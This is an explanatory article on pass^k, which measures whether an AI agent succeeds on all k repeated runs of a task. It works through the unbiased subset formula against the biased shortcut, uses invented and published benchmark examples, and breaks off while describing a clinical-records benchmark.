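# Pass^k: measuring whether an AI model succeeds every time, not only on average

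## Why run the same test on a model more than once?

Pass^k, read "pass hat k", measures how reliably an AI model completes a task. It is the chance that the model succeeds on every one of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over all the tasks in a test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for AI systems that handle customer-service requests, and researchers have since used it for programming, office administration and engineering software. Researchers more commonly give a model each task once and report the share it got right.

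One attempt can mislead because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. Suppose a model is adding up an invoice and gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at a decisive digit. About four attempts in five will continue with the right digit. The others will continue with a wrong one, and the model will base every later token on text that contains the error, leading to a wrong total.

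*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this random draw as unsurprising. It is more surprising that answers still vary in practice at "temperature" 0, a setting at which the model should always choose the most likely token.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each of twelve AI set-ups ten times, without changes, on the same 500 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used collection of real software faults. The gap between each set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An announced improvement of two or three points can therefore be luck if each system was run only once. The differences can be larger with a weaker model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of AI systems that trace failures to their root cause, one system using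 the weaker of two models scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same cases.

Running a test several times makes the average score less subject to chance. It also lets evaluators distinguish the tasks a model solves dependably from those it solves only some of the time. A single run can't do this, however many tasks the test contains.

### Tasks, runs and success rates

A *task* is one test item with a fixed rule for success, such as a question with one correct answer or a job to carry out. In one task from τ-bench, a second language model plays a shop customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. After the conversation, a program checks the shop's database and the replies to the customer. The attempt succeeds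 if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the replies included both amounts, and fails otherwise.

A *run* is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. Papers also call it a trial, attempt or rollout. If the task changes records, those changes need to be undone before the next run, since a leftover refund, for example, would alter its starting conditions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on business chores such as insurance claims and hotel bookings, restoring the starting database and opening an isolated session before each run.

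The *per-task success probability*, p, is the chance that a single run of a given task succeeds. It varies by task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of 90% on one task and 50% on another. The probability also depends on which model attempts the task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compare a task to a school assignment, which has an intended difficulty but is harder for some pupils than for others.

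A tester can only estimate p, the model's chance of succeeding on a single run, by counting successes, and the estimate is rough when there are few runs. If p is 0.9, the model will succeed on all four of four runs about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). So a model can pass four runs in a row and still fail one run in ten on average.

*Mean accuracy* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. It is the figure given in most published results, often under the name pass@1. It is useful for estimating how likely a model is to succeed on a single try at a task picked at random from the set, but it may not match the model's success rate on any individual task. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two tasks. The model succeeds with probability 0.2 on the first, which makes up three quarters of the work, and with probability 0.8 on the second, which makes up the rest. Mean accuracy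 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, but the model doesn't succeed 35% of the time on either task.

Two more words come up constantly, because most of the research on repeated runs concerns models that do things as well as answer. A language model on its own only produces text. To issue a refund or repair a program it needs software around it that lets it read files, call tools and take actions, and that feeds the results back to it. This software is the *harness*, or scaffold. An *agent* is a language model that works through such tools over several steps. (Anthropic's guide also speaks of an "evaluation harness", which is the separate software that administers the test.)

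An agent's test result depends on both the model and the harness. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models in two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, on 17 programming tasks from engineering simulation, with five runs of each task. For five of the six models, the chance of at least one success in three runs was higher with SimpleAgent than with OpenHands. But the highest score for succeeding on all three runs, 78.8%, came from Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands.

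### Two models with the same average

An invented example shows what the mean leaves out. Two models each attempt five tasks, with four runs per task. Ticks mark successes and crosses mark failures.

| Task | Model A, runs 1 to 4 | Successes | Model B, runs 1 to 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 3 of 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | 3 of 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 3 of 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 of 4 |
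| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 3 of 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 of 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 0 of 4 |
| All | | 16 of 20 | | 16 of 20 |

Both models succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, a mean accuracy of 80%. Model A failed once on each of four tasks, so it solved only one task every time. Model B's four failures were all on the same task, so it solved the other four every time.

A tester who ran each of the five tasks only once would not see this. Each column of ticks and crosses shows one run through the tasks, and for both models every column contains four successes and one failure. The tester would record 80% for each model and conclude that they are equally good.

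The two models are quite different to use. The owner of Model B can find out which task it fails, give that task to a person or another model, and rely on Model B for the rest. Four runs per task don't guarantee that Model B will keep succeeding, but relying on it this way is much safer than relying on Model A. Four of Model A's five tasks are *mixed tasks*, meaning that some runs succeeded and others failed, and the owner can't tell beforehand which run will fail. However, Model A has shown that it can do all five tasks, and Model B has not.

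Contrasts like this also occur in real tests, and they can be starker than in the invented example. Li and colleagues gave 18 models the same 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Two models had nearly the same mean accuracy, 58.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 57.4% for Kimi-K3, whose developer has published its weights. The difference is well within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20 runs for 231 tasks and on none for 147, which leaves 129 mixed tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on only 68 tasks and failed every time on only 31. The other 408, four fifths of the test, were mixed. GPT-6 Astra therefore resembles Model B, and Kimi-K3 resembles Model A. Li and colleagues counted technical errors, such as a broken connection to the model, as unsuccessful runs, so some failures may not be the model's mistakes.

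*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar split in a smaller experiment, in which an agent running on the model Sonnet attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The agent succeeded at least once on 24 tasks but every time on only 12. With one run per task, it might have passed any of the 24, and the results would not have shown which 12 it could pass every time. The inconsistency didn't show in the average score either. On reruns, tasks with an earlier success tended to score lower than before, and tasks with an earlier failure tended to score higher. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the mean score over all tasks rose by 0.03 or less for every model in the study.

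### Three ways to score repeated runs

After running each task several times, a tester has to combine the results into one number. Besides the plain average, there are three common ways to do this. The tester can give credit for a task if at least one run succeeded, which is the idea behind *pass@k*. They can grade only the most common answer across all the runs, which gives a *majority-vote score*. Or they can give credit only if every run succeeded, which is the idea behind *pass^k*.

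Which model does better on the five tasks in the table depends on the rule used to combine the runs. Under the at-least-once rule, Model A gets credit for all five tasks and Model B for four. Voting gives the same result, provided that the tasks have answers that can be compared, because three right answers outvote one wrong one on each of Model A's mixed tasks. If every run must succeed, Model B gets credit for four tasks and Model A for one. Each rule suits a different practical use, and the right one depends on what happens to a failed run.

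Suppose a programming task comes with automatic tests. A developer can ask a model for ten versions of a program, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The other nine use computing time but do no other harm. The developer needs to know whether at least one of the ten will be good, and the at-least-once rule measures that. Milletarì and Kundu put the question as "Can retries rescue the task?" If the tests are too weak to catch a faulty program, though, the developer cannot pick out the good version even when there is one.

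When a customer asks for a refund, the agent changes the shop's records and money moves. There is usually no automatic test to catch a wrong refund before the customer sees it, and the customer can't choose the best of ten conversations. The shop also receives the same sort of request repeatedly, so it needs to know whether the agent would treat all of the next ten customers correctly. The closest measure of this is a score that requires success on every run. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k with this kind of work in mind. They contrasted such work with code generation, where unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) make it sensible to count a single success.

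Voting suits a case between the two, in which no test can pick out the right answer but the user can make several calls before acting. The shop could ask a model five times whether a return qualifies under its rules, then follow the most common answer. The vote has to come before the refund, or the shop would pay the customer five times. Voting also needs answers that can match. "Eligible" and "not eligible" are easy to count, but two correct programs will rarely be the same line by line, so the developer with a set of tests gains little from a vote. The score measures the result of all five calls together, so a shop that makes only one call per customer will not get the same performance.

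*SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests programming agents with three runs per task, uses at least one success in three as a measure of capability, the average as what to expect from a single run, and three successes in three as a measure of reliability. For many of the agents, the reliability score was only a half or a third of the capability score. The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. Both scores equal the mean accuracy when k = 1, but the gap between them widens as k grows, because pass@k requires only one success in k runs and pass^k requires every run to succeed.

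## How is pass^k defined and calculated?

Pass^k adapts an older measure, pass@k, which researchers used for models that write computer programs. The two measures share most of their mathematics, and the same tempting shortcut gives the wrong answer for both.

### From pass@k to pass^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs, on 164 hand-written problems and checked its programs with unit tests. The paper took pass@k from Kulal and colleagues (2019), who had a model write k programs for each problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program per problem and 70.2% when it wrote 100.

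Scoring exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy result, because one lucky program can determine whether a problem counts as solved. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 programs per problem and used all 200 to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Three years later, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, rather than in at least one. They describe pass@k as a measure of *discovery*, because it shows how much extra attempts help an agent find a solution, whereas customer service needs *reliability and consistency*. They kept mean accuracy as their main score and reported pass^k alongside it. Every run of a τ-bench task starts with the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer. The runs differ only in what the agent and the simulated customer, both language models, write, so pass^k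 shows whether the agent can handle different conversations about the same request.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that all k runs succeed is p × p × … × p, or p^k. The probability that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks in a test, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

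Chen and colleagues present three problems that a version of Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. If the test contained only these problems and k were 8, the scores would be as follows.

| Problem | One run | At least one of 8 (pass@8) | All 8 (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | almost 100% | 43.0% |
| Harder | 17% | 77.5% | almost 0% |
| Hardest | 0.5% | 3.9% | almost 0% |
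| Average | 35.8% | 60.5% | 14.3% |

### Counting groups of runs

In a real test, the tester has to estimate p^k for each task from the number of runs, n, and the number that succeeded, c.

In the invented example above, Model A failed run 1 of its first task and succeeded in runs 2, 3 and 4. These four runs form six pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4. The last three pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for this task is 3/6, or 50%.

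The same count works for any numbers. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that one can choose from n runs. A group contains only successes if all its members come from the c successful runs, and there are C(c, k) such groups. The estimate for one task is therefore

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k runs succeeded, no group of k contains only successes and the estimate is zero. For pass@k, the tester counts the groups that contain only failures and subtracts their share from one:

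pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the example, only one attempt failed, so every pair of attempts includes at least one success and pass@2 is 100%. For a whole test, the tester calculates the estimate for each task and then averages the estimates.

This subset formula is *unbiased*, meaning that a single estimate may be too high or too low, but the average over many repeats of the test would be right. Before the test, every group of k runs has the same chance, p^k, of being all successes. The formula gives the share of groups that were all successes, so its average is also p^k. Because the groups overlap, 45 groups drawn from ten runs hold much less information than 45 separate sets of runs would, but the overlap doesn't change the average.

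*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives both formulas with two conditions. First, k can't be larger than n, so five runs can't yield an estimate of pass^8. Second, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. They are exchangeable only if the tester resets the task's records before each run.

The numbers of groups can become very large. There are C(200, 100) ways to choose 100 programs from 200, a number with 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoided such numbers by multiplying small fractions one at a time. For pass^k the equivalent is

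c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

This is the chance of drawing k successes in a row from the n runs without putting any back. Each success drawn leaves one fewer among the remaining runs.

### Why the shortcut is too high

Raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k is a common but biased way to estimate p^k. The estimate is exact when c/n equals p, but c/n is usually a little above or below p, and the resulting errors don't cancel out on average.

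The smallest case shows why. Suppose p is 0.5 and the tester makes two runs to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 25%. Both runs succeed a quarter of the time, only one succeeds half of the time, and neither succeeds a quarter of the time. The subset formula gives 100%, 0% and 0% for these outcomes, which averages to 25%. The shortcut gives 100%, 25% and 0%, which averages to 37.5%. The whole excess comes from the second outcome, where the shortcut gives 25% even though only one run succeeded.

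Chen and colleagues describe the equivalent shortcut for pass@k as drawing runs with replacement. Each drawn run goes back into the pool, so it can be counted several times. For pass^k, this means a single success can be counted as two or more.

When k is 2, the average of (c/n)² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. The error, p(1 − p)/n, is the variance of c/n, a measure of how much it fluctuates from test to test, and is positive unless p is 0 or 1. The shortcut is also too high at larger values of k because p^k climbs more and more steeply as p rises, so a lucky set of runs raises the score by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For pass@k, Chen and colleagues found the opposite error, with 1 − (1 − c/n)^k consistently underestimating the true value.

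For example, a tester might make ten runs to estimate pass^8 for an agent that succeeds on a task with probability 0.8. The true value is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Subset formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
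| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten. With eight successes, only one of the 45 groups avoids both failures, which gives 1/45, or 2.2%. With nine successes, nine groups avoid the failure, each leaving out the failed run and one of the nine others, which gives 9/45, or 20%. Weighting each result by how often it happens gives an average of 16.8%, exactly the true value, while the shortcut averages 28.7%.

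More runs reduce the shortcut's error slowly. For the same agent, the shortcut averages 22.7% with 20 runs and 19.7% with 40. A tester who went from ten runs to 40 would tend to see the score drop by nine points even though the agent had not changed. Adding tasks doesn't correct the error, because the shortcut is too high on average for every task that the agent solves only some of the time. The subset formula's errors can be too high or too low, so they tend to cancel out over a large set of tasks.

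### One task's estimate is not a forecast

The 2.2% in the table is easy to misread. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers to explain pass^k in *AgentWorld*, which presents a system for testing agents with simulated users of different personalities. In their example, an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, so its pass^8 is 2.2%, and they conclude that there is only a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience.

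The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The 2.2% is the chance that eight of the ten completed runs, picked at random, are all successes. An agent with a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row would have a p of about 0.62, but this agent succeeded in 80% of its runs. If its true p is 0.8, the chance is 16.8%. Allowing for uncertainty about p makes little difference. Someone who considered every value of p equally likely before seeing eight successes in ten runs would put the chance at about 17%.

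The formula can be this far off for one task and still be unbiased, because its low and high estimates balance out, but only on average over many tasks. If the agent succeeds in all ten runs, the formula gives 100%, which isn't a forecast either, because an agent with a p of 0.8 gets ten out of ten about one time in nine. For a prediction about one particular task, the plain success rate and its margin of error are more useful.

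Pass@k can be misread in the same way. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation for a testing tool, gives an example in which three of five runs succeed, so pass@5 is 100%. That figure means that at least one of those five runs succeeded. If p is 0.6, there is still a 1% chance that the next five will all fail.

One run can also sharply change a single-task estimate of pass^k. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times for each combination of task and simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a refund was allowed, success rates ranged from 88% to 94%, while pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. These figures correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, so one additional failure cut pass^8 by more than half.

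### When k equals the number of runs

Many testers run each task only k times, so n = k. There is then only one group of k runs, the complete set. The formula gives 1 for a task if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so pass^k is the share of tasks on which the agent never failed.

*BC-Bench* (2026), which tests programming agents on business-management software, runs each task five times and reports pass^5 in this way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks with no failed run as a direct measure of reliability, alongside the mean success rate as a measure of capability. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, gives agents three attempts at each task and calculates both pass^3 and pass@3 from them. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded all three times on 15 tasks (a pass^3 of 31.2%) and at least once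 on 26 (a pass@3 of 54.2%), so 11 tasks had mixed results.

This version needs no formula, is easy to explain, and is still unbiased. But with only k runs, each task scores either 1 or 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scores the same on that task as one that never succeeded. Making more runs than k gives partial credit and a steadier average, which is why Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem.

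The shortcut's error is easiest to see when k equals the number of runs. A model that succeeds in four of five runs on a task has not met pass^5's requirement of five successes, yet the shortcut gives it 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 19 successes in 20 runs and k = 20, the shortcut gives 36%.

### Which formula do papers and tools use?

Most sources use the subset formula. Yao and colleagues gave it when they introduced the metric, and BC-Bench and AgentWorld both include it. It also appears in *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.multi_samples.pass_hat_k*, part of a toolkit from the business-software company SAP. The Scorio software library describes its version as the chance that k randomly selected answers are all correct. Microsoft's tool uses the subset formula to score pass@k and keeps the shortcut only for comparison.

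The names are less settled. Scorio's documentation lists "G-Pass@k" as another name for pass^k, and the online explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives the pronunciation of pass^k as "pass power k".

The study of business tasks by Li and colleagues is an exception. They gave the subset formula in their appendix but reported the shortcut, which they acknowledged is biased. They chose it because the subset formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it difficult to tell weak models apart on hard tasks. For example, a model that succeeds 15 times in 20 gets the same pass^20 as one that never succeeds.

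This is a drawback, but the choice of formula changes the published results considerably. Li and colleagues reported pass^20 from 20 runs, so the subset formula would give the share of tasks that a model solved every time. They also published those counts, so readers can compare the two formulas.

| Model | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Subset formula | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 241 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
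| GPT-6 Astra | 231 | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 128 | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68 | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |

Grok-4.3 never solved any task 20 times out of 20, but its published score is above zero. Kimi-K3's published score is two points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, although there were two fewer tasks that it solved every time. The shortcut adds most to the scores of models with many tasks that they solve on some attempts but not all, particularly tasks that they nearly always solve, so it can favour the less consistent of two models.

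For GPT-5.4, the published 95% confidence interval runs from 26.7% to 34.5% and does not include the 25.2% from the subset formula. Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, which accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but does not correct the shortcut's bias.

Unlike the other models' scores, Claude Opus 5's published score matches the subset formula to two decimal places, even though the table's caption gives the shortcut as the method for every model. With 160 mixed tasks, the shortcut would almost certainly have produced a higher number. If that score did come from the subset formula, the published gap of 0.6 percentage points between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small. Using the subset formula for both models gives a gap of 2.0 points.

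In their later paper, Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on that study, derive exact expressions for the sampling error of the unbiased formula.

### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake is to raise the mean accuracy of a whole test to the power k, whereas the shortcut at least starts from each task's own success rate. For the three Codex problems above, mean accuracy is 35.8%, and 0.358⁸ is 0.03%. The correct pass^8 is 14.3%, nearly all of it from the easy problem. For GPT-6 Astra on the business tasks, the same mistake would turn a mean accuracy of 58.3% into a pass^20 of 0.002%, although the model succeeded in all 20 attempts on 45.6% of the tasks.

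*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) first equates pass^k with the overall success rate raised to the power k, which is correct if every run has the same chance of success. It then shows that if that chance, p, varies, the average of p^k is at least as high as the average p, raised to the power k. The chance nearly always varies in a test made up of different tasks, so the first formula gives too low a figure, often by a very wide margin.

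Another mistake is to count unit tests as runs, for example by setting n to ten and c to the number of tests passed when a programming task has ten unit tests. Those ten results come from a single program, and one faulty line may cause several tests to fail together. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programs, one that passed four of its ten tests and another that passed two of its five. Neither program works, and both passed 40% of their tests, but treating the tests as runs gives the first a pass@5 of 97.6% and the second 100%.

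The mistake can make pass^k just as misleading. If a program passes nine of its ten tests, the run has failed, but the formula would give a pass^5 of 50%. If the program passes all ten, the formula would give 100%, which would make a single run look like proof of perfect reliability.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated three agents attempting ten tasks eight times each. Counting each test as a run produced average pass@5 scores of 96% to 98%, compared with 0% to 12.5% when they counted complete runs. They describe the mistake as current practice, but a simulation in their own test framework doesn't establish how common it is elsewhere. In a small trial on five tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a real agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task. Despite its name, their corrected measure, "reliability@k", uses the formula for at least one success in k runs,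 so it isn't comparable with pass^k.

Scores at different values of k aren't comparable either, because pass^k falls as k grows unless the agent solves each task either every time or never. An agent that succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 has a pass^3 of 73%, a pass^5 of 59%, a pass^8 of 43% and a pass^20 of 12%. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.85 is worse at every k, but its pass^3 of 61% is higher than the better agent's pass^5. The studies above use values of k from 3 to 20, and their tasks differ as well. If a study publishes the number of successes for each task, readers can calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of runs and compare agents on the same tasks at the same k.

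## What does the gap between mean accuracy and pass^k show?

Mean accuracy depends only on how many runs succeed, while pass^k also depends on how those successes are spread across tasks. This is why Models A and B in the first section have the same mean accuracy but different pass^k.

Suppose many more runs revealed those two models' true probabilities of success. Model A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task. Model B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the other 20%. Both have a mean accuracy of 80%.

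Model A has a 0.8⁸ chance of succeeding eight times in a row on any given task, so its pass^8 is 16.8%. Model B's pass^8 is 80%, because it succeeds on every attempt at four fifths of the tasks. Pass@8 reverses the order. Model A almost always succeeds at least once in eight attempts, so it scores nearly 100%, while Model B stays at 80% because extra attempts don't help with the tasks it can't do.

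Most real models fall between these two. Model C, also invented, always solves half of the tasks and solves each task in the other half with probability 0.6, which again gives a mean of 80%.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pass^2 | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| Pass^3 | 51.2% | 80% | 60.8% |
| Pass^8 | 16.8% | 80% | 50.8% |
| Pass^20 | 1.2% | 80% | 50.0% |
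| Pass@8 | almost 100% | 80% | almost 100% |

### Why spreading out the probabilities raises pass^k

For a given mean accuracy, Model A has the lowest possible pass^k and Model B the highest.

Mean accuracy is the upper limit on pass^k. Multiplying a probability by itself can't make it larger, so p^k is never above p, and the average of p^k is never above the average of p. The two averages are equal only if every task has a p of 0 or 1, as Model B's tasks do.

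For a given mean accuracy, pass^k is at its lower limit when the model is equally likely to solve every task. If a model solves each of two tasks with probability 0.8, its chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8% on each. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.7, the mean is still 0.8, but the chances of eight successes become 43.0% and 5.8%, which average 24.4%. The average rises because p^8 curves upward, so the gain on one task is larger than the loss on the other. The same curvature makes the shortcut formula too high.

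If p is the probability of success on each task, making these probabilities more unequal without changing their mean never lowers the average of p^k. Pass^k is therefore lowest when all tasks have the same probability of success, and it then equals the mean raised to the power k. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. A mean accuracy of 80% is compatible with any pass^8 from 16.8% to 80%, and even a mean of 95% is compatible with any value from 66% to 95%.

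*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a quick check for hidden differences between runs, which is how far pass^k lies above its lower limit, the mean raised to k. The paper takes a large distance to mean that the runs don't behave like independent draws with one fixed chance of success. When k is 2, the distance equals the variance of p across tasks: 0 for Model A, 0.16 for Model B and 0.04 for Model C. But a large distance is normal in a test made up of different tasks, so it isn't evidence that one run of a task influenced another. The check is more informative for repeated runs of a single task, where a large distance would suggest that something changed between groups of runs, such as the state of a server.

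The spread also depends on the mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, so the same model can have a different gap on another benchmark.

### What the gap means for two runs

The gap has a simple meaning when k is 2. For one task, the difference between p and p² is p(1 − p), so over a whole test

mean accuracy − pass^2 = the average of p(1 − p).

If a task is run twice, the probability that the first run succeeds and the second fails is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The two runs therefore have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and the gap between mean accuracy and pass^2 is half of that.

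Model A has a gap of 16 points at k = 2, so two runs of the same task have different outcomes 32% of the time. Model B has no gap, so two runs of the same task always have the same outcome. Model C has a gap of 12 points, so two runs have different outcomes 24% of the time. All of these differences come from the half of the tasks that it solves with probability 0.6, where two runs have different outcomes 48% of the time.

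The identity also holds for estimates from real data if the tester uses the subset formula for pass^2. With three runs per task, each task has three pairs of runs, and in a mixed task two of those pairs disagree. If 30% of tasks are mixed, 20% of all pairs disagree, and the gap at k = 2 is half that, or 10 points.

Milletarì and Kundu's analysis of uncertainty helps explain why a single run per task can't reveal the gap. They divide the variance in results into the randomness within tasks, which is the average of p(1 − p), and the variance of p between tasks. For one run on a randomly chosen task, the two parts add up to the mean multiplied by one minus the mean, which is 0.16 for all three invented models. In Model A all of the variance is within tasks, in Model B it is all between tasks, and in Model C 0.12 is within and 0.04 between. A tester who runs each task once can calculate the total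 but not the size of each part.

Mean accuracy limits how large the gap can be. At a mean accuracy of 80%, the gap at k = 2 can't exceed 16 points, and at 95% it can't exceed 4.75 points. A four-point gap is therefore a quarter of the maximum at 80% but close to the maximum at 95%.

### What happens as k grows

Going from k to k + 1 lowers pass^k by the average over tasks of p^k(1 − p), the chance that a task's first k runs succeed and the next one fails. The curve flattens as k grows, because fewer tasks are likely to succeed k times in a row.

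As k grows, p^k approaches zero unless p is exactly 1, in which case it stays at 1. The pass^k curve therefore levels off at the share of tasks that never fail, which is zero for Model A, 80% for Model B and 50% for Model C. Model C has nearly reached that level at k = 8, because a task with a p of 0.6 has less than a 2% chance of eight successes in a row.

A model with a higher mean accuracy can also have a lower pass^k at larger k. For example, a model that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others has a lower mean accuracy than Model A, but its pass^k is higher from k = 2 onwards (70% against 64% at k = 2).

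A flat stretch of the pass^k curve is weak evidence that the model never fails on the tasks it usually passes. Suppose Model B's good tasks had a p of 0.99 instead of 1. Its mean accuracy would be 79.2% and its pass^8 73.8%, so the curve would seem to level off at around 75%. But pass^20 would be 65.4% and pass^100 would be 29.3%. Tasks with rare failures look much like tasks without failures until k is large, and a tester with 10 or 20 runs per task can't measure pass^k beyond k = 10 or 20.

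### Always solved, mixed and never solved

When a tester makes exactly k runs of each task, pass^k and pass@k together divide the tasks into three groups:

- **Always solved:** pass^k, the share of tasks with no failed run.
- **Mixed:** pass@k minus pass^k, the share with both successes and failures.
- **Never solved:** 1 minus pass@k, the share with no successful run.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* divides tasks the same way, into "consistently solved", "inconsistently solved" and "never solved". It reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness, on tasks such as using a browser or an office program. GPT-5 therefore solved roughly 36% of the tasks every time, 42% only some of the time and 22% never.

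Here is an invented test with 200 tasks and five runs of each.

| Group | Tasks | Share of tasks | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 110 | 55% | 550 of 550 |
| Mixed | 50 | 25% | 130 of 250 |
| Never solved | 40 | 20% | 0 of 200 |
| All | 200 | 100% | 680 of 1,000 |

Mean accuracy is 68%, pass^5 is 55% and pass@5 is 80%. The 13-point gap between mean accuracy and pass^5 comes from mixed tasks, which the model passed on some runs and failed on others. Successes on these tasks made up 130 of the 1,000 runs. Failures on the same tasks made up another 120, which accounts for the 12-point gap between mean accuracy and pass@5. The two gaps add up to 25 points, matching the 25% of tasks that were mixed.

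The gap at k = n comes only from successes on mixed tasks. If each of the 50 mixed tasks had succeeded once in five runs, the gap would have been five points, although a quarter of the tasks would still have been mixed. Tasks that always fail don't affect the gap because they add nothing to either score.

This is why a model that fails nearly every time can also have a small gap. Suppose a much weaker model takes the same test. It always solves ten tasks, succeeds in 20 of the 50 runs on another ten, and fails every run on the remaining 180. Its mean accuracy is 7% and its pass^5 is 5%, so the gap is only two points. The first model has a larger gap, 13 points, but always solves 11 times as many tasks.

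A model can have a small gap between mean accuracy and pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three runs) because it fails consistently. *SWE Atlas* treats a small gap as a sign of high consistency, which is right only if consistent failure counts as consistency. Of its 14 combinations of model and harness, Gemini 3 Flash has the smallest gap, with a mean accuracy of 15.7% and a pass^3 of 7.7%, but also the second-lowest mean. A task with mixed results has one or two successes in three runs, so a gap of about eight points means that between 12% and 24% of tasks had mixed results. The model therefore failed all three runs on between 68% and 80% of the tasks.

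The sizes of the three groups also depend on the number of runs. For Model A, about 32% of tasks will be mixed after two runs, 59% after four and 83% after eight, even though its chance of success stays the same. Another run can move a task from "always solved" or "never solved" to "mixed", but not back. The groups are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same number of runs.

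At any fixed number of runs, Model A's tasks are more likely to have mixed results, with both successes and failures, than those of any other model with a mean of 80%. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general point for a model that makes a group of attempts at a problem with the help of varying hints. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts has mixed results with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. If the average p stays the same, making p vary more from hint to hint can only lower the average of this probability. The same proof applies when p varies from task to task.

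### When a model is wrong in the same way every time

On a task in the "never solved" group, a model might give the same wrong answer in every run or a different one each time. Pass^k and pass@k treat both cases alike because they use only whether each run succeeded.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *CliniCARE-Bench* by also comparing the answers. They tested AI agents on questions about real hospital records with identifying details removed. In one type of case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record and returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate because data are missing, or indeterminate because the evidence is medically ambiguous.

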